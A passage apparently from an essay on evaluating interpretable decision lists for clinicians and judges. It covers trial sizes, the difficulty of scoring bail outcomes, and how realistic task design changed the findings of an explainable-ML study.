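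A trial with two groups of 55 clinicians is feasible, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited twice that total online. Judges are scarcer, and a trial of the same size would need four times as many as Esthappan interviewed. Bail decisions are also hard to score, because researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They could instead ask judges to apply a list to a described defendant, or plant an error in the list and count how many judges notice it.

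Even a large trial can mislead if the task is too artificial. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) modified an earlier experiment on detecting fraud in online shopping to make it more like the real job. It reached drastically different conclusions and found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods it tested helped. A trial of a decision list with written cases would therefore need a follow-up on the ward, where the doctor has to find out whether the patient is confused before applying a rule that depends on it.
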